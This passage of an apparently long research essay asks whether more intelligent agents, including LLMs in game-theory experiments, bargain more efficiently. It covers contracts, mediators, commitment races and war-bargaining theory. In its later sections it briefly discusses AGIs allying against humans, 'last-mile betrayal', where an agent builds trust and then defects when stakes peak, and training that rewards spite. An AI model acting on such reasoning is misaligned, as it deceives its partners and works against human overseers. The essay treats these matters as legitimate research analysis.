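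One of the games was a traveler's dilemma with claims from $2 to $5 and a bonus and penalty of $2. The models earned only about $2.19 on average, although they would have earned $5 each if both had claimed $5. The game theorists who played the original version mostly claimed close to the maximum, but a high claim was much less risky for them. It paid off if about 2% of the others claimed the maximum, even if all the rest claimed $2. In the models' version, that share has to exceed one-half. Their low claims are therefore weak evidence that they reason more rigidly than people.

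Tewolde and colleagues then added several mechanisms that can make cooperation an equilibrium. In one, players can delegate their decision to a mediator, a program whose plan everyone knows in advance. A good mediator cooperates if all players have delegated to it and defects otherwise, so a player gains nothing by staying out.

In another, players can sign a contract that moves points between them. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the contract requires a lone defector to give the other player 1.5 points. A selfish player will then cooperate whatever the other does, because cooperating earns 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector.

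The models had to write the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which one to use. The table averages results across four dilemmas, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation that gradually replaces less successful models with more successful ones.

| Mechanism | Gain captured by all six models | After successful models spread |
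|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with a new partner each round | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, at least with enough rounds and information about the past. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the models still had to find the better one. The high figures in the last column support a version of the claim, that capable, selfish agents reach efficient outcomes once they can make binding commitments or expect to meet again. However, these figures come from small games with few options, where one well-written proposal is often enough.

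More capable models made better use of the mechanisms. With a mediator available, Gemini 3 Flash captured 85–87% of the gain for itself, while GPT-4o captured 24%, because it often failed to delegate even when that was clearly best. Turning off Gemini's reasoning made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o also regularly missed the better outcome in a one-shot stag hunt, where neither player gains by abandoning it.

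### What the prompt asked for

These experiments gave their models quite different goals.

| Study | Goal in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Reasoning models contributed less |
| Affonso | Rules, past moves and a request for a choice | Cooperation from 1.5% to 71.5% |
| Yadav and colleagues | Maximize the whole system's revenue | 6–79% of the simple program's output |
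| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximize your own points | Newer models defected in one-shot games and mostly cooperated when they could bind themselves |

Nearly all of the models in the last study defected in one-shot games because of the goal in their prompts. When a prompt specifies no goal, a model falls back on habits from its training, which unsurprisingly differ between developers.

But the goal explains less of the disagreement than the table might suggest. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in most of their rounds in Affonso's games and almost never in the one-shot games, where they were told to maximize their own points. Models given that same instruction captured about 77% of the available gain in the prisoner's dilemma when they played it repeatedly, so repetition accounts for much of the difference. The goal probably matters more in a known last round, where two Claude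 models with no instruction to be selfish still often cooperated.

The goal also cannot explain differences between models with the same prompt. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were told to maximize the group's revenue, but one completed almost five times as many tasks as the other.

A more direct test changes the goal but keeps the models the same. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to write strategies for several games with either a collective or a selfish attitude. The models then turned their strategies into code, which the researchers tested against every possible history of a short four-player game.

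In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68% of the time with the collective prompt and 8% with the selfish one. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For Claude and GPT, the gap between prompts was about twice the widest gap between models given the same prompt. All three models are small, so these results don't show how the effect changes with capability. But anyone comparing models under a single prompt could easily mistake a difference in how they interpret the instructions for a difference in ability.

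Following instructions closely isn't always good for the group. When every strategy came from a selfish prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups did almost as badly as possible in the public goods game. Gemini's groups still did well, because its selfish strategies kept cooperating until near the end. If more capable models carry out selfish instructions more faithfully, they could leave their users worse off as a group.

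### Hundreds of agents

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. Users tend to copy others who earn more. The table shows total payoffs on a scale from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
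| Shared natural resource | 91% | 15% |

In the larger groups, 81–91% of users ended up with a selfish strategy. This may be partly because contributors get less back in a larger group. The pot in the public goods game doubles before the players share it, so someone who contributes a token gets back half of it in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperative agents by chance, and these groups earn enough for others to copy them.

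In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, imitation of successful players instead raised cooperation to nearly 100%. Those players played in groups of two or three and could sign contracts, use mediators or retaliate against a particular partner. The 512 users' agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Without any of these mechanisms, imitation lowered payoffs in both studies. Neither study tested contracts in a large group, where one player's refusal to sign might block an agreement.

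### Agents that write their own laws

In a second version of his fishery, Rehm let the agents make binding rules. They could propose laws written as short computer programs, preview their effects, and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member.

When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This increase is sizeable but not statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could only just feed five agents over the whole game, the share was 5% with or without laws.

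In the harshest version, the lake eventually yields 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents. Unless the group has built up savings, somebody has to leave or starve. Only 2.5% of groups with laws avoided starvation, even though expelled members don't count as starved. Laws that would expel a member named in the preview made up 17% of all proposals across the three versions, but only 1.6% of these expulsion laws passed.

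Expelling a member leaves that member worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement. But if all five agreed to choose the member by a fair lottery, each could expect to benefit before the draw. Each would have an 80% chance of remaining in a group that the lake can feed, whereas without such a deal only about 9% of agents were left at the end.

Voters were more willing to accept a removal when they couldn't see whom it would affect. Rehm put the same law to them in two forms. When the preview named the member who would be removed, 8% voted for the law. When the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview showed no one leaving, 55% did. Showing voters the full program didn't close this gap, although most of them described the removal in their own words.

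Extended reasoning raised the share of groups that avoided starvation in the harshest version from 2.5% to 27.5%. Agents who reasoned longer proposed and passed more expulsions, and all eleven groups that survived expelled at least one member. But a starting treasury of 100 units helped just as much without extended reasoning, and ten of the eleven groups that survived that way kept all five members.

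## How far do these results extend to agents smarter than any human?

Nobody has tested an agent smarter than any human, so predictions about how such agents would bargain must rely on theory or extrapolate from results on people and current models. In theory, agents that reason better should make fewer mistakes, such as overlooking a trade, defecting by accident or wrongly assuming that their interests are opposed. But some surplus goes to waste even when everyone reasons perfectly.

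### Hidden values

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one of the simplest deals, the sale of a single object. Ana owns the object and Ben wants to buy it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only a range for what it is worth to the other. The two ranges overlap, so neither can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile. They proved that no bargaining procedure can then make the sale happen exactly when Ben values the object more than Ana does, unless it forces someone to take part at an expected loss or an outsider adds money.

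Suppose Ben's value for an object and Ana's cost of giving it up are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ben's value is higher half the time, by 1/3 on average, so the most that trade can create averages 1/6. To capture all of it, a procedure has to give Ben the object whenever Ana's cost is below his value *v*, which happens with probability *v*. But Ben could pretend his value was slightly lower, trade on the same terms as a buyer who really had that value, and gain a little more than that buyer from each trade. To keep him honest, the procedure has to let his expected gain rise with *v* at the rate *v*, which makes it at least *v*²/2. Over all possible values, that averages 1/6. The same argument gives Ana another 1/6, so together they must expect 1/3, which is twice what their trades create, and somebody else would have to pay the missing 1/6.

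Without outside money, the best voluntary procedure lets the sale happen only when Ben's value exceeds Ana's cost by at least 1/4. It yields an average surplus of 9/64, about 84% of the first-best surplus. The worthwhile sales that fail are the least valuable ones, but they make up 44% of the total.

A simple procedure can reach this limit. Ana and Ben each write down a price, and if Ben's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the best equilibrium, Ana writes two-thirds of her cost plus 1/4, and Ben writes two-thirds of his value plus 1/12. If Ana's cost is 0.4 and Ben's value is 0.6, she writes 0.52 and he writes 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

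Two naive traders who always wrote the truth would capture the whole surplus in this game, while two perfect reasoners capture at most 84%. More intelligence wouldn't help the perfect reasoners, because neither is making a mistake. They can also capture less than 84%. If Ben always writes 0 and Ana always writes 1, they never trade, but neither can gain by changing only their own number.

This is a counterexample to the limit form of the claim, but the theorem doesn't cover every deal with hidden information. If Ana's cost is either 1 or 4 and Ben's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. In the supply contract that Liang and Xu studied, the equilibrium was also almost fully efficient. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results showing that markets approach full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. If Ana and Ben could commit to a procedure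 before learning their own cost or value, both could expect to gain from a fully efficient one.

Even where the theorem applies, bargaining skill may not matter much. In the uniform case, a fixed price of 1/2 that each side can only accept or refuse captures 75% of the surplus, and the best possible bargaining adds only about 9 percentage points. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studies traders who think only a few steps ahead instead of reasoning perfectly. He finds that if nobody can observe how many steps each trader takes, only randomly chosen fixed prices give all of them reason to be honest. But the used-car dealers wasted far more surplus than the theorem makes unavoidable, so smarter dealers could in principle have recovered a lot of surplus.

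### Bluffing about a fight

Hidden information can also make agents fight when both would prefer to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight instead of agreeing on the war's likely result. He argues that many standard explanations don't answer this. For example, a state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but it would do even better by settling on the same terms without fighting.

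Suppose Ana and Ben dispute something worth 100. If they fight, Ana has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs her 10. Fighting costs Ben either 10 or 35, and Ana considers the two equally likely. Ben therefore expects 30 from a fight if his cost is low and 5 if it is high. If Ana demands 70, he accepts in either case. If she demands 95, he accepts only if his cost is high. Otherwise he fights, and she expects 50. Demanding 95 earns her 72.5 on average, compared with a certain 70, so she demands 95, and half the time they fight and lose a combined 20.

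Ben can't prevent this by announcing that his cost is low, because he would say the same if it were high. Fearon shows that such free announcements don't change what Ana demands. Mobilizing troops is more convincing because it is costly, but it can make war more likely. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and took little notice. More intelligent leaders would still have known that Russia had a reason to bluff.

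*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that incentives like these will matter more as AI systems improve. Today's systems still have trouble exchanging information even when they share a goal. Once they can exchange it well, the remaining obstacle will mostly be incentives to withhold it.

### Promises without a court

Fearon's other main explanation applies even if neither side has a secret. Suppose Ana and Ben share an income of 100 a year for two years, and the winner of a war in the first year would get all of it. Ana would have a 60% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year, because Ben is growing stronger. A war would cost each side 10.

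If Ana fights now, she expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110. If she waits, Ben can give her at most this year's 100. Next year she would expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from a war, so he would have no reason to give her anything. She therefore fights. Ben expects only 70 from the war, so both would prefer a deal that gave her 120 over the two years and him 80. Ben would sign such a deal today, but Ana can see that he would break it next year.

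Neither side can solve a commitment problem through intelligence alone. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that these problems often require a commitment device, which either restricts what the agents can do or penalizes them for breaking their word. Clifton gives the example of two countries that claim the same indivisible holy site. A lottery would be better for both than a war, but the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to.

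### Racing to commit

The ability to make binding commitments solves that problem but creates another. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do so at about the same time, they crash.

Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide 100 and get nothing if they make incompatible demands. Each can either lock in a demand for 60 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one commits, that player gets 60 and the other gets 40. Committing is the better choice if the other player's chance of committing is below 20%. In one equilibrium, each commits 20% of the time, so they both commit and get nothing 4% of the time. If the demand they can lock in is 80, these figures rise to 60% and 36%. In the other equilibria, one player commits and the other gives way.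 They then divide the full 100, but each would rather be the one who commits.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could race to make commitments before one another. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to another agent's commitment once it learns of it, so each agent has reason to commit before it has learned much about the others. They might therefore make their most important commitments before they are wise enough to make good ones. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily but have slightly different ideas of which demands are fair. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war. He thinks the problem might be serious.

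Clifton points to a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents who disagree about fairness. Suppose Ben thinks an even split of $10 is fair and Ana demands $6. Ben accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so Ana expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by asking for more than half. If she demands $6 anyway because she honestly thinks it fair, they fail to agree about one time in six, which wastes about 17% of the surplus on average. This is far better than certain war, but the policy deters only agents that haven't already committed to a demand.

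*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic, arguing that a superintelligence could resist this pressure by committing before it simulated its counterpart. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The remaining claim is that the method might keep a small overlap between two demands from becoming a disaster.

### Proof instead of promises

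The best reply to these problems is that very capable agents might be able to prove things that people can only assert. If Ben could prove what a fight would cost him, he would do so whenever the cost was low, because Ana would then demand 70 instead of 95. If he offered no proof, Ana would conclude that his cost was high and demand 95. He would accept either demand, so they would never fight. In the sale of a single object, buyers with low values would prove them to get a better price, and the seller would infer that a buyer who offered no proof probably had a high value. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem no longer applies once nobody's value is secret.

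This stops working when the proof would also reveal something that has to stay secret. Fearon describes how Russia expected to defeat Japan easily in 1904, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Russia might have offered better terms if it had known how strong Japan was, but Japan's advantage depended partly on secret plans and intelligence. Clifton suggests that AI systems could get around this by having copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the two sides needed to reach a deal. He writes that an efficient equilibrium always exists if agents can also disclose information on the condition that the other side doesn't exploit it.

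AI systems might also read each other's code. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) describes a program by Moshe Tennenholtz that plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching, so cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But the program defects if the other player's code differs by even one character. Each side also has to be sure that the code it reads actually controls the other's behavior.

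Finally, two systems could bind themselves by building a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. The contracts and mediators that helped current models cooperate are simple versions of the same idea.

Few of these solutions depend directly on intelligence. Tennenholtz's program is only a few lines long, which makes it easy to check. An agent on a private server can't prove to others what program it is running, however intelligent it is. Greater intelligence may even make verification harder. Clifton points out that running simulations that need a lot of computing power might be the only way to find out how willing a very complex agent is to fight. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities, partly because people find such systems hard to interpret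 and their capabilities hard to measure.

| Cause of lost surplus | Does better reasoning remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trades, misread interests, slips | Mostly | Advice, practice, good market rules |
| Hidden information | Not by itself | Verified disclosure, many buyers and sellers |
| Promises that nobody can enforce | No | Courts, readable code, future dealings |
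| Incompatible commitments | Partly | Conditional commitments, a shared standard of fairness |
| Goals that reward harming the other side | No | Different training |

Institutions also have requirements and drawbacks. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises the problem that an outside authority can enforce a deal correctly only if it knows what the agents agreed to. Whoever runs the system may also want to profit from it. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a profit-maximizing broker who controlled all trade in the uniform case would allow a sale only when Ben's value exceeded Ana's cost by at least 1/2, which would halve the first-best surplus.

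Intelligence could still help indirectly, because smarter agents might invent better ways to verify and enforce their agreements. But Clifton worries that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect each other or design transparent successors. Even an agent that could make itself transparent might refuse if doing so took time and left it vulnerable to a rival.

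Better information can also hurt the party it is meant to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which an AI advises someone defending against an attacker. The defender would do better if the AI could commit to saying nothing. But the attacker knows that the AI will have an incentive to disclose the facts once it learns them, so a promise of silence isn't credible. The result concerns the defender's payoff, not the total payoff, but it shows that even a well-informed and well-meaning agent can need a way to make binding commitments.

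### Would superintelligent agents work it out?

The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes two common arguments that AGIs would cooperate with each other, and calls both plausible. The first is that they could inspect each other's code. The second is that an agent whose counterpart reasons the same way can treat their two choices as one. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it would then compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperate without a contract. This second argument rejects the standard assumption that each player takes the other's choice as given. It is most convincing for near-copies, and much less so for systems that different developers trained in different ways.

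Agents far more intelligent than people might find solutions that nobody has thought of yet, so our failure to solve the problem of commitment races is weak evidence that they would fail too. This more general argument for optimism has some force, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would still apply to a superintelligence unless it changed one of the theorem's conditions, for instance by making private values verifiable.

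Clifton is not confident that AI systems will use peaceful bargaining strategies by default. People may dictate how the systems bargain, training may give them humanlike habits, and even perfectly rational agents may aim for different cooperative equilibria. If agents have full information, can randomize, and can make promises that depend on each other's promises, they can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. There are usually many such outcomes, and the agents would still have to choose the same one.

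The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, takes a position between these two in an agenda from April 2026. The agenda focuses on "safe Pareto improvements", in which the parties agree in advance to make failure less destructive but otherwise bargain exactly as they would have. Suppose two AIs are negotiating the values of a successor they are building, and one of them would set off a doomsday device if talks failed. They could agree beforehand that, if talks fail, they will fight without the device. Both would then be better off whatever they demanded, and they wouldn't need to agree on what is fair.

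The group expects advanced AI systems to use such agreements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because the systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might strictly forbid its AI from changing its own goals without human approval, which would prevent some of these agreements if no human was left to ask. Even if these agreements work, they reduce the losses from conflict without ensuring a fully efficient deal.

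### Beyond the tested range

The experiments on people cover a narrow range of ability. A commenter in the forum discussion *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* objected that we can't learn anything about AI or intelligent aliens from Jones's comparison of American universities, because they don't have our motivations and the comparison covers only part of the human range. We can extrapolate little from such data. In the George Mason estimates, mutual cooperation rose from 22% to about 32% when both players scored one standard deviation above average. If that trend stayed linear, cooperation would reach 100% at about eight standard deviations above average, but given the margin of error, that point could be anywhere from four to 78.

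The relationship between intelligence and efficiency may not be linear. In the forecasting markets, bubbles became more common as models improved and then disappeared, so someone who stopped testing during the rise would have predicted that better models would produce even more bubbles.

It also matters whether agents improve equally or one becomes more capable than the other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the stronger of two agents is better able to find and exploit flaws in the other. If both improve equally, that advantage disappears, but some of the benefits may too, because each agent gets better at hiding what it would accept as well as at working out what the other would accept. In the supply contract negotiations, the stronger models took longer to agree, which is at least consistent with this concern.

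Laboratory stakes are small, and larger ones could change the incentives. If a single betrayal in the repeated dilemma paid 100 instead of 5, because it ruined the other side, sustaining cooperation would require about a 98% chance of another round, up from 50%. The same report describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. In an experiment with small, constant stakes, such an agent would look like a reliable partner. Clifton adds that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously with the capabilities of the parties. More capable agents could therefore waste a smaller share of the surplus and still lose more, since 2% of 10,000 is 200 and 20% of 100 is 20.

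Most experimenters also tell participants exactly what each outcome is worth to them, which fixes the first-best surplus in advance. More intelligent agents might invent deals that nobody had considered and so raise the first-best surplus. They could then create far more value than people do while capturing a smaller share of what was possible. But they would also have to settle questions that experimenters usually answer for participants, such as how likely each side is to win a fight. Clifton notes that parties who disagree about such estimates may need to bargain over them first.

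Agents' goals may matter as much as their reasoning ability. The experiments on cooperation among language models found large differences between developers' models, and more capable systems may not have more cooperative goals. Clifton warns that training could reward spite. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent that gives up one point to make its opponent lose three gains two points relative to that opponent. Two such agents might destroy a lot of surplus without making any mistake by their own standards.

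Studies of language models also go out of date quickly. Many of the results come from models at least two years old, and even the newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, are no longer the strongest in use. Newer models may already avoid some of the failures that these studies found, such as contracts on which one side was bound to lose money. The Center on Long-Term Risk found in informal tests that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. The Center is unsure whether general progress in AI will fix this, because agents can become very good at most tasks without having thought carefully about an unfamiliar way of bargaining.
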